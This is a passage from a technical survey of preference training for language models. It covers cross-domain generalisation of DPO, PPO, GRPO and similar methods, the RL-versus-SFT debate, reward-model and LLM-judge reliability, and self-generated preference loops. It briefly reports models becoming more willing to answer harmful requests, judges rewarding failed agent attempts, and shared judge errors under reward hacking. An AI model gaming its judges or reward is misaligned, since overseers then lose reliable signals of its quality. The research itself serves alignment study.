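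The OLMo results make it hard to rank the methods. ORPO, the worst method on Llama, is the best on OLMo by 11 points. DPO has a gap of about zero on OLMo, but its win rates in both domains are within three points of the SFT model's, so it had hardly any improvement to lose on unfamiliar tasks.

Diversity fell here too. Llama's score for differences in meaning between summaries of the same news article was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit, 0.41 after KTO, 0.35 after GRPO, 0.32 after ORPO, 0.24 after DPO and 0.21 after PPO. Karouzos and colleagues write that online methods preserve diversity better than offline ones, but this doesn't hold consistently when the training data comes from Reddit alone. Of the two online methods, PPO has the lowest score of all, and GRPO scores above ORPO and DPO but below KTO.

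### Adding news to the SFT stage

A developer who has no preference labels for news may still have news articles with summaries. To test whether these examples help, Karouzos and colleagues changed the SFT data to a mixture of Reddit and news, or to news alone. The preference labels still came only from Reddit. The table gives win rates on news, in per cent.

| Preference training on Reddit | Llama: Reddit SFT | Llama: mixed SFT | Llama: news SFT | OLMo: Reddit SFT | OLMo: mixed SFT | OLMo: news SFT |
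|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.07 | 57.31 | 54.90 | 39.04 | 40.40 | 38.24 |
| DPO | 58.09 | 68.50 | 56.82 | 41.70 | 66.90 | 60.40 |
| KTO | 51.10 | 55.40 | 56.41 | 39.64 | 62.06 | 58.70 |
| ORPO | 35.30 | 57.03 | 57.10 | 54.00 | 56.60 | 43.74 |
| PPO | 59.69 | 58.10 | 60.14 | 41.70 | 42.92 | 43.00 |
| GRPO | 58.78 | 60.74 | 63.09 | 42.80 | 55.87 | 52.14 |

For Llama, mixed SFT without preference training scores 57.31% on news, about the same as DPO, PPO and GRPO reach without training on news articles. The gains from mixed SFT and preference training overlap. After Reddit SFT, those three methods add 22 to 24 points on news, but after mixed SFT, DPO adds 11, GRPO adds 3 and PPO adds 1. This may be because much of what Llama learned from Reddit preferences was how to write a decent summary of any text, which news examples also teach. Among the methods that use no synthetic preferences,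 DPO after mixed SFT gives the best news score for both models.

OLMo shows a different pattern. Mixed SFT alone barely changes its news score, but it raises DPO's score from 41.70% to 66.90% on news and from 40.74% to 87.78% on Reddit. There is no obvious reason why adding news articles would double the win rate on Reddit posts. It is more likely that the Reddit-only DPO run hardly trained, for reasons unrelated to the domains. If so, OLMo's first DPO result is weak evidence of how DPO generalises.

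The order of the stages mattered as much as their content. Llama scored 56.40% on news after SFT on news and then Reddit, but 35.22% when the order was reversed. Karouzos and colleagues take this to mean that a model should learn the style of the target domain first. But the model trained on news last also scored 20 points lower on news than one trained on news alone, which suggests that these results are sensitive to details. The researchers fixed the random seeds and reported one score per configuration, so it is unclear how much the scores would change if someone repeated the training.

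### From engineering to cooking

The second test changes the subject but keeps the format. Karouzos and colleagues trained the models on questions and answers from a Reddit forum for engineers, using its users' votes as preferences, and tested them on a forum about cooking. The judge compared each response with the answer the cooking forum's users preferred.

All the gaps are small, between −7 and +5 points for the models trained only on engineering, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the change of domain leaves helpfulness largely unaffected. But preference training gave Llama little improvement to transfer. The pretrained model already won 61.37% of comparisons on cooking questions, and the best preference method, GRPO, reached 62.00%.

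Preference training on engineering questions made OLMo worse at cooking questions than it had been after SFT. SFT on engineering raised its win rate on cooking from 57.34% to 64.35%. Preference training then lowered it to between 57.53% and 58.55% with DPO, KTO, PPO and GRPO, and to 48.08% with ORPO. The first four methods removed nearly all of SFT's gain on cooking, but a developer who tested only on engineering would have noticed almost nothing, because win rates there stayed within two points of the SFT model's. The loss is also hard to see in the generalisation gap, which changed sign but stayed small. OLMo's SFT model was 3 points better at cooking than at engineering, and the models trained with those four methods were 3 to 4 points worse.

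A model's answers can change in ways that win rates don't measure. In one example, a user asked whether chopped vegetables under a roast turkey add flavour or serve some other purpose. The Llama model trained with DPO on engineering mostly explained how the vegetables keep fat from smoking, burning or starting a fire in the oven. After mixed SFT, the answer was about stock and gravy. Karouzos and colleagues observe that judges often rate the engineering style as helpful, so a win rate can stay level while the answers become less like a cook's.

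The same example also shows that the comparison answers can be easy to beat. The forum's preferred answer ignored the question and recommended roasting potatoes under the turkey. The quality of the reference summaries may also differ between Reddit and news, which would affect the generalisation gap. Comparisons on the same target, such as SFT against DPO on news, avoid this problem because the references stay the same. They still depend on a single judge, GPT-5-nano, and on two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

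Safety training on one kind of harm can help or hurt on another, depending on the method. In a later version of their paper, Karouzos and colleagues added a safety test that doesn't use comparison answers. They trained models on preferences about cybercrime requests, then measured how often responses to requests about violence passed OpenAI's moderation system. The pretrained OLMo's responses passed 48% of the time. After SFT and KTO on cybercrime, the pass rate was 62%. After SFT and ORPO, it was only 42%, even though ORPO had raised the pass rate on cybercrime requests from 36% to 48%.

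### Does reinforcement learning generalise better than SFT?

PPO beat SFT on news in both of these studies (by less than three points for OLMo), which fits the popular claim that reinforcement learning generalises while SFT memorises. Most of the evidence for that claim comes from tasks where a program can check the answer, so it doesn't involve human preferences.

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared further SFT with PPO, using a program to check the answers for PPO, on a card game and a navigation task. Both methods started from the same SFT checkpoint of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and used equal amounts of computation. In the card game, the model has to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the unfamiliar test. In the navigation task, the model learns to give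 compass directions such as "north" and then has to use relative ones such as "left". The prompt always states the rule. The table shows the percentage of card games solved and the percentage of navigation steps that were correct under the changed rule.

| Task | Starting checkpoint | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as an image | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
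| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, but by only 3 to 11 points. In navigation, most of the difference between the two methods comes from the sharp drop in SFT's scores. Reinforcement learning failed when Chu and colleagues applied it to the base model without SFT, because the responses were too disorganised to score. It also couldn't restore the performance of a model that had already had too much SFT.

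Part of the collapse occurs because models ignore parts of the prompt that never varied in training. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trained models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and then renamed the moves (for example, "1" meant up). After SFT on bare answers, a Qwen model solved 98% of the familiar puzzles and none of the renamed ones. When Lin and colleagues kept the new instructions in the prompt but scored the responses by the old names, the model succeeded 93% of the time, so it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the new names. When they used random words for the moves in each training example, the success rate on renamed puzzles rose to between 84% and 92%.

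Varied prompts were not enough for the card game, however. On the rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, with face cards worth 11 to 13, varied prompts raised success only from 6% to 7% for Qwen and from 0% to 6% for Llama. Training on written-out reasoning instead of bare answers raised it to 86% for both models. Combining the two raised it to 89% for both, compared with 80% for Qwen and 76% for Llama under reinforcement learning. The combination also did better than reinforcement learning on most of the harder problems. For example, after training on six-by-six Sokoban grids with one box, Qwen solved 40% of ten-by-ten grids with two boxes using the combination and 10% using reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did better for Llama on card games with five cards, at 37% to 23%.

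These comparisons somewhat favour SFT. The reasoning examples came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning, so the SFT models learned from the output of the method they were being compared with. And on Sokoban, their Llama model solved only 43% of the familiar puzzles after reinforcement learning, which makes it a weak baseline. Still, the study establishes that the SFT loss itself doesn't prevent a model from following new rules.

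Another objection is that results depend on when the model is tested. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, tested checkpoints throughout SFT and found that performance under the changed card rule peaked early and then fell, while performance under the familiar rule kept improving. Reinforcement learning restored much of the loss but rarely exceeded the early peak. They found the same pattern when they trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on six benchmarks in other areas. Its average score peaked at 55.26 during SFT, fell to 51.11 by the end of SFT and rose to 54.64 after reinforcement learning.

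That average combines improvements and declines. After reinforcement learning, the model was about 4 points above its early peak on two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, but 9 points below it on following instructions. A developer would need examples of the unfamiliar task to know when to stop training at the early peak, because the loss on familiar problems doesn't show it.

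Jin and colleagues suggest that SFT might cause this kind of forgetting because many sets of cards have several correct equations, but SFT trains the model towards the one in the dataset and away from the others. A program that checks answers, by contrast, accepts any of them. The same reasoning applies to summaries, since an article has many good ones, although no program can identify them.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern over time. The team trained Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long, verified solutions. Scores on several tasks outside mathematics fell early in training but later rose above their starting level. After eight passes through the data, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%. The number of passes mattered more than the number of examples.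 With the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 problems gave 59.9%, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. Studies that stop after one pass could therefore underestimate SFT.

It isn't clear how this fits with the early peak that Jin and colleagues observed, since their second experiment also trained on mathematical reasoning. Differences between the models may partly explain it, because Ren and colleagues found that weaker models improved little on the same data or got worse. The quality of the solutions also mattered. Qwen3-14B's score on a programming test fell from 37.5% to 20.4% after training on a lower-quality mathematics dataset, but rose to 55.1% after training on the verified solutions. The models also became more willing to answer harmful requests. These results all compare SFT models with their starting points, so they show that SFT can generalise but don't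 show that it does so as well as reinforcement learning.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) using equal amounts of data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve tasks in other areas, where reinforcement learning raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8. Ordinary SFT did worse, but it used one correct solution per problem, while reinforcement learning used eight attempts. When they gave SFT the same number of correct solutions (about 39,000), most of the difference disappeared. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match the total, made the two methods roughly equal. They attribute this to coverage, because larger datasets contain more examples of rare solution methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often on other tasks.

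SFT came out ahead when 90% of its examples were from the version of Qwen2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning and 10% were from the stronger Qwen3-14B. As with the puzzles, SFT did best on data from a model that reinforcement learning had already improved. Even in the smaller datasets, solutions from a model related to the one being trained led to better results on other tasks than solutions from the stronger model.

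Some of these scores probably measure whether a model gives its answer in the expected form, which is a useful skill but a narrower one than reasoning about new subjects. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where guessing among ten options would score about 10%, Hou and colleagues report 9.2% for the base model, 45.7% after reinforcement learning and 1.1% after SFT on solutions from Qwen3-14B. Jin and colleagues measured 65.7% for the same base model after SFT. Lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain a score of 1% when the same base model can reach 66% after SFT, so the lower figure suggests that the scoring program couldn't find the answers.

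The original claim that reinforcement learning generalises better than SFT still has support. *Reasoning Before Translation*, a 2026 study of legal translation, reports that reinforcement learning consistently beat SFT and lists similar findings for document classification and medical questions. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), on models that process images and text, accepts that SFT generalises less well and tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT data. Together, the replies to the claim suggest that the difference depends on the data, the length of training and the strength of the model. But SFT with ordinary data did worse in each direct comparison, so the replies don't show that the difference never existed.

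Ren and colleagues' 2026 work included models as large as InternLM2.5-20B and Gemma3-27B, and found that SFT on mathematics could also help these larger models on other tasks. They trained on demonstrations rather than preferences, so the work doesn't settle how well larger preference-optimised models do on unfamiliar tasks. Karouzos and colleagues warn that larger models might generalise differently from the ones they tested.

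Results from checkable tasks may also not carry over to preferences. A checker can verify that an equation equals 24 whichever values the cards have, so it is as reliable under the new rule as under the old one. A reward model, however, only estimates what Reddit users like, and news readers may want something else. DPO fits neither side of the dispute because it is an offline method, like SFT, but also learns from rejected responses. On Llama's news summaries, it did about as well as PPO and GRPO, so in that case at least, the model didn't need to train on its own outputs to improve on an unfamiliar task.

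## Can reward models and model judges be trusted on unfamiliar tasks?

A developer who has comparisons of Reddit summaries but wants good news summaries could have a reward model, or a language model acting as a judge, choose the better summary in each pair of news summaries, and then train the policy on those choices. But a reward model fitted to Reddit preferences hasn't been trained on news either, and if it labels the news pairs badly, the policy learns its errors.

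### Explicit and implicit reward models

Explicit and implicit reward models can start from the same language model. When the network reads a prompt x and a response y, it produces a hidden representation h(x, y), a long list of numbers that encodes much of the text's meaning. An explicit reward model multiplies these numbers by learned weights u and adds up the results:

r_explicit(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

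An implicit reward model uses the score from DPO instead:

r_implicit(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

Developers can train explicit and implicit reward models on the same preference pairs with the same loss, but training a policy with DPO already produces an implicit one. Researchers usually measure a reward model by its accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher, and random guessing gives 50%.

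Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit and implicit reward models using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each reward model on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on new pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on familiar data and in over 90% of those on unfamiliar data. Across five unfamiliar settings, the implicit model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

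Two of the five settings isolate one kind of shift each. To test prompt shift, the team trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested on comparisons of news summaries. To test response shift, they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, but had Llama-3-8B models write new responses and GPT-4 label them. The implicit model did worse in both, though they ran these tests only on the smallest model.

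A few points of accuracy can matter a lot to the policy. Lin and colleagues used each reward model to label new responses for two more rounds of DPO. The policy's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels, and to 11.1% with the implicit model's.

Earlier work left mathematics and code to later studies, which found different results there. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both types of reward model on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They tested them on new UltraFeedback pairs, on the same pairs after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish, and on mathematics and code. They then repeated the experiment, training on the mathematics dataset RewardMATH instead. The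 table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
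| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

After training on chat, the implicit models were 6 points less accurate than explicit ones on reworded responses but 10 points more accurate on mathematics and code. The earlier finding therefore applies to shifts among chat, instructions and summaries, where the explicit model seems to be the safer labeller, but not to every unfamiliar task.

The advantage on mathematics and code also doesn't hold generally when the domain changes. After training on mathematics, both implicit and explicit models performed close to chance on chat and code. The implicit models failed even on mathematics pairs from another benchmark, which the explicit models labelled almost perfectly.

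### Why the wording matters

Razin and colleagues explain the difference by how training changes each type of score. In their simplified setting, responses are one word long and the hidden representations stay fixed. If "yes" is the chosen response and "no" the rejected one, DPO raises the output score of "yes" and lowers that of "no", but leaves the output scores of "sure" and "nope" unchanged. The probabilities of "sure" and "nope" can still change, because probabilities must add up to one, but they change by the same factor, so their implicit rewards remain tied. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting, an implicit model's accuracy on words missing from the training data stays at exactly 50%.

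An explicit reward model learns a direction in the space of representations. If "sure" has a representation similar to that of "yes", training that raises the reward for "yes" also raises the reward for "sure".

With longer responses, an implicit reward model can do worse than guessing. Making one word more likely at a given position makes the alternatives less likely, including its synonyms. To test this, the team wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained models to prefer agreement. Both implicit and explicit reward models labelled the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right about 2% of the time. Eight training responses are an extreme case, and on UltraFeedback the implicit models stayed above 50% accuracy after paraphrasing and translation.

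According to an older explanation, an implicit model struggles because it has to learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on pairs of routes, one valid and one invalid. On new networks, the implicit model picked the valid route 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model (98.0%), even though it generated no valid routes when used as a policy.

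This is possible because the implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed, not how large it is. An implicit model can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ even if the probability of generating a correct response has grown by at most a factor of e^(δ/β). For δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. A model that initially produced a correct response once in 10²⁰ attempts would still need more than 10¹⁵ attempts, on average, to produce one.

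The result is encouraging for self-labelling, since a model may recognise a correct solution to a problem it can't solve. But this model learned to recognise solutions from correct labels on the same kind of problem, and a developer facing a new task doesn't have such labels.

### Adapting a reward model without new labels

Unlabelled text from the new domain is often easy to get. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) use it in their method, DIAL, to train an explicit reward model on labelled pairs from the source domain and unlabelled prompts and responses from the new domain.

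The model has two output layers. The reward layer learns from the source pairs in the usual way. The other, the critic, learns to give source texts higher scores than target texts, with a limit on how steeply its scores can change. The largest average difference it can achieve is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the source representations would have to move to match the target ones. The language model meanwhile adjusts its representations to shrink this distance. If it succeeds, a good answer in Korean may end up near good answers in English, and the reward layer will score it highly.

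A bound motivates the method:

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) · W₁

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the domains, and K limits how fast the reward can change between nearby texts. The analysis assumes that the same true reward applies in both domains, so it doesn't cover preference shift. Matching the two domains overall doesn't guarantee that good responses in one line up with good responses in the other. In Wu and Choudhury's example, the right choice is the vegetable among fruits in the source task and the fruit among vegetables in the target task. The model could line up the fruits of one task with the vegetables of the other and still learn the wrong rule, "not fruit".

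They tested DIAL on a model with 2 billion parameters. The table compares it with a reward model trained only on source labels and with one trained on target labels, included to show what was achievable. The first three rows give average accuracy, and the last gives the rank correlation with human scores.

| Source → target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
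| Formal rewrites → original Reddit posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled safety examples → full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Fragments of arguments → whole essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

DIAL matched the model trained on target labels when only the language changed. This case was favourable because the target data was a machine translation of the same kind of Reddit answers, with the same preferences attached. Moving from fragments of up to about 100 words to essays of 200 to 600 words is more like a new task, and DIAL closed only about 14% of the gap there. Adding an SFT loss on the source data, which uses no target text, did about as well (0.562).

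DIAL can also address response shift during training. In an experiment on when to refuse requests, Wu and Choudhury treated the policy's latest responses as the target domain and readapted the reward model after each round of PPO. The policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than with a fixed reward model.

### Language models as judges

A language model can also judge by writing a verdict, without a reward layer and often without being trained to judge. Its accuracy then depends heavily on whether it can do the task itself. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on three kinds of task with known correct answers. Across models, the correlation between task accuracy and judging accuracy was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for factual questions and 0.90 for code.

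The same study measured self-preference, a judge's tendency to choose its own answers. Much of this preference was justified, because strong models usually had the better answer. But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but in such cases they chose their own answer more often than weaker models did.

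Such figures may reflect poor judgement rather than favouritism, because a model is least able to judge the questions it gets wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges often voted for that answer too. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline. Some of the larger models still showed a clear bias. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B was 20 percentage points more likely to vote for its own wrong answers than for another model's, though this result comes from only 20 problems.

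This correction offers little reassurance about self-generated preference data. When both responses in a pair come from the model being trained, a preference for its own work can't affect which one it picks, but it can still pick the wrong one because it fails to recognise the correct answer. It's also unclear how much it helps for the judge to reason before giving a verdict. Chen and colleagues found that this substantially reduced harmful self-preference, while Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects against their baseline, including increases for some Qwen models.

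Judges also become less consistent on harder questions. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how often thirteen models contradicted themselves when comparing answers. Their inconsistency scores were about 200% higher on the hard set than on the easy one. A contradiction means at least one judgement is wrong, but a judge can also be consistently wrong, so this measure may miss many errors.

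Judges can also differ in the kind of error they mostly make. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a phone, and examined the cases that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judge, 71 of 78 such cases were failed attempts judged successful. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of 48 were successful attempts judged failed. Training on the Qwen judge's labels would therefore reward some failed attempts.

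Models trained specifically to judge can have the same problem. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three models to pick the correct answer from pairs written by older, weaker models. With all three training methods they used, every judge was less accurate on difficult mathematics problems when the answers came from newer, stronger models. Retraining on the stronger models' answers helped. The judges were also less accurate on new questions from the same dataset than on training questions paired with different answers. A judge could similarly become less accurate as the policy it scores improves during training.

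Model judges can still be reliable on some hard tasks. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) split the grading of proofs into one check of the final answer and four checks for particular kinds of reasoning error. Together, the checks agreed closely with human graders, reaching an F1 score (which combines missed errors and false alarms) of 0.93. But people had to know which errors to look for, so the reliability depended partly on human knowledge.

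### When the generator and the judge share an error

Suppose a model usually calculates the chance of drawing two aces from a pack as though the first card were put back. When it judges its own solutions, it makes the same assumption, so it accepts the wrong ones and rejects the occasional right one. Sampling more solutions mostly repeats the mistake, and training on the model's judgments makes the mistake even more likely.

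Taking a majority vote among repeated verdicts removes random variation but not the judge's consistent errors, so it improves the labels on problems the judge usually gets right and makes them worse on problems it usually gets wrong. If the judge picks the wrong solution 70% of the time, a majority of nine independent verdicts picks it 90% of the time. If the judge errs 30% of the time, the same vote cuts the error rate to 10%.

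Something similar occurs in programming. *Coding Triangle* (2025) had models judge test cases, which pair an input with the output a correct program should give. QwQ-32B was up to 90% accurate on official test cases. When models judged test cases they had written themselves, they erred mostly by approving incorrect ones.

Adding different models to the panel helps less than one might expect, because their errors are correlated. If the average correlation between the errors of k judges is ρ, the panel is worth about

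k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, counting the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. No number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and when they agreed unanimously they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, against 71.8% for its best member. Many of these items divide people as well, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings, but the correlation was similar when Kohli used a benchmark of response comparisons.

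Several verdicts from one model probably help even less. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels. It found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calculates that, at a correlation of 0.9, twelve judges remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones, even though their average looks much steadier than a single verdict.

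Lower correlation doesn't guarantee many fewer shared mistakes, because the judges' individual error rates matter as well. For two judges that wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% are both wrong on 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, and on about 2.5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.3. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured this rate of shared mistakes for pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, the rate rose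 slightly.

Some shared errors can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about each claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Two judges that accept both claims share an error, whichever claim is true. Using the models' written verdicts, the team found that up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could establish that at least 11% were. It can't catch judges that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, which is how the model with the card problem would behave. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves a related limit for judges that give scores. Without extra assumptions, an error that all the judges share can't be detected from their scores and the disagreements between them. Detecting it requires information from outside the panel, such as an answer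 key or a human label.

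## How does a model generate its own preference data?

Most methods that train a model on its own output repeat the same loop but differ in where the chosen response and the label come from. The more of these the model supplies, the less outside information is available to reveal errors that its responses and labels share.

### The basic loop

The loop usually starts from an SFT model. One round has five steps:

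1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current model.
2. Score each response.
3. For each prompt, mark the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. If all the scores are equal, drop the prompt.
4. Train the current model on these pairs with DPO, using a frozen copy of it as the reference policy.
5. Repeat from the new model, usually with new prompts.

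Suppose the prompt asks why bakers let bread dough rise twice. The model writes four responses, and a judge gives each one three separate scores out of five. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used these numbers of responses and scores.

| Response | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A: explains what each rise does | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 |
| B: explains only the first rise | 3, 3, 4 | 3.33 |
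| C: explains both, but inside a long recipe | 4, 3, 4 | 3.67 |
| D: answers only that yeast needs a rest | 2, 2, 3 | 2.33 |

A becomes the chosen response and D the rejected one, while B and C go unused. DPO then makes A more likely relative to D. In the next round, the new model writes four responses that mostly resemble A, with average scores of 4.67, 4.67, 4.33 and 4.33. The gap between best and worst has shrunk from 2 points to a third of a point, and a difference that small could easily be noise in the scoring.

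The loop produces a pair whenever the scores differ. If all four responses had been wrong, one of them would still have become the chosen response.

### The model's own responses with outside labels

If the model generates only the responses, the preference labels can come from people, a reward model or a stronger language model. Training on a fixed dataset instead risks response shift. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a model trained with DPO on a fixed set of human comparisons of chatbot replies. As the model moved away from its starting point, it kept getting more accurate at ranking the responses in held-out comparisons, but the win rate of its own responses against the starting model's peaked and then fell.

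On-policy data should help because the labels cover what the model currently writes. If the model has started to end every answer with an irrelevant disclaimer, the disclaimers will appear in the samples and a labeller can mark them down. This addresses response shift but not prompt shift, because the loop only uses the prompts it is given.

The benefit also depends on the model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) compared a fixed dataset with on-policy data over two rounds of DPO. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and PairRM, a small model that compares responses, labelled both kinds of data. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent.

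| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B (SFT) | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Fixed | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
| Own responses | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
| Fixed, then own | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |
| Own, then fixed | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 |
| Own, then own | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 |

Llama always gained more from its own responses than from fixed ones, while Phi-2 always did better with the fixed ones. The order mattered for Zephyr, which reached 33.28% when trained on fixed data first and its own responses second, but only 19.16% after two rounds on its own responses.

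Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. A weak model first needs varied responses to learn broadly what the labeller prefers, and then benefits more from high-quality ones. To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than those in the fixed dataset but less varied. In the first round, Llama's responses added 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own (5.6) and much less than the fixed data (12.7). After a round on fixed data, Zephyr's own responses added the most (12.5 points), followed by Llama's (8.6) and more fixed data (3.0).

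Much of the apparent effect of on-policy data may therefore come from the quality and variety of the responses rather than from which model wrote them. Zephyr's own responses kept a lead over Llama's in the second round, but without the length correction both score about 37%.

Sun and colleagues also propose using PairRM to compare the model's own responses with the fixed ones, then training on whichever kind wins more often. At the start, Llama's own responses won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. Across five models with three starting points each, this rule led to the better data for DPO in 14 of 15 cases. It was less reliable with another loss, SLiC-HF. Llama's win rate fell from 28.88% to 12.66% after a round of SLiC-HF training on its own responses, even though the rule favoured them.

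These experiments used general chat prompts for both training and testing, so they don't measure performance on unfamiliar tasks. But they suggest a risk that a model comparable to Llama on ordinary chat could be comparable to Phi-2 on a new kind of task, if it writes poor responses to those prompts.

Errors in outside labels can also limit performance. He et al. compared DPO on fixed pairs with an online version in which a trained reward model labelled new responses. On the dialogue data, the fixed human labels gave a win rate of 84.3% against the SFT model, and the online version gave 81.7%. On AlpacaEval, after training on UltraFeedback, the figures were 69.1% and 68.9%. The online pairs matched the model's current responses better, but the reward model's errors may have cancelled the benefit.

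### The model's own responses against reference answers

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which needs no scores. SPIN reuses the prompts and reference answers from SFT, always marking the reference answer as chosen and the model's own response as rejected. After each round, the new model generates a new set of rejected responses. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes a training toolkit, notes that the loss is identical to DPO's, with the previous round's model as the reference policy.

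Like SFT, SPIN trains the model towards the reference answers, but it also trains the model away from its own current answers. For example, if the reference answers to cooking questions are numbered steps and the model writes one long paragraph, SPIN penalises the paragraph.

Chen and colleagues prove that the loss reaches its optimum only when the model's responses have the same distribution as the reference answers. At that point, any given response is equally likely to be chosen or rejected, so the pairs no longer favour one response over another. The quality of the reference answers therefore limits how much the model can improve. SPIN also needs a reference answer for every prompt, so a developer would need example answers for any new task.

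The original experiment included tasks unlike the training prompts. Chen and colleagues trained the Zephyr SFT model on 50,000 examples from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot dialogues. Its average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which includes school mathematics and multiple-choice science questions, rose from 58.14 to 63.16. Chen and colleagues describe the reference answers as human, but some are clearly a chatbot's, such as one that begins "I don't have access to current data".

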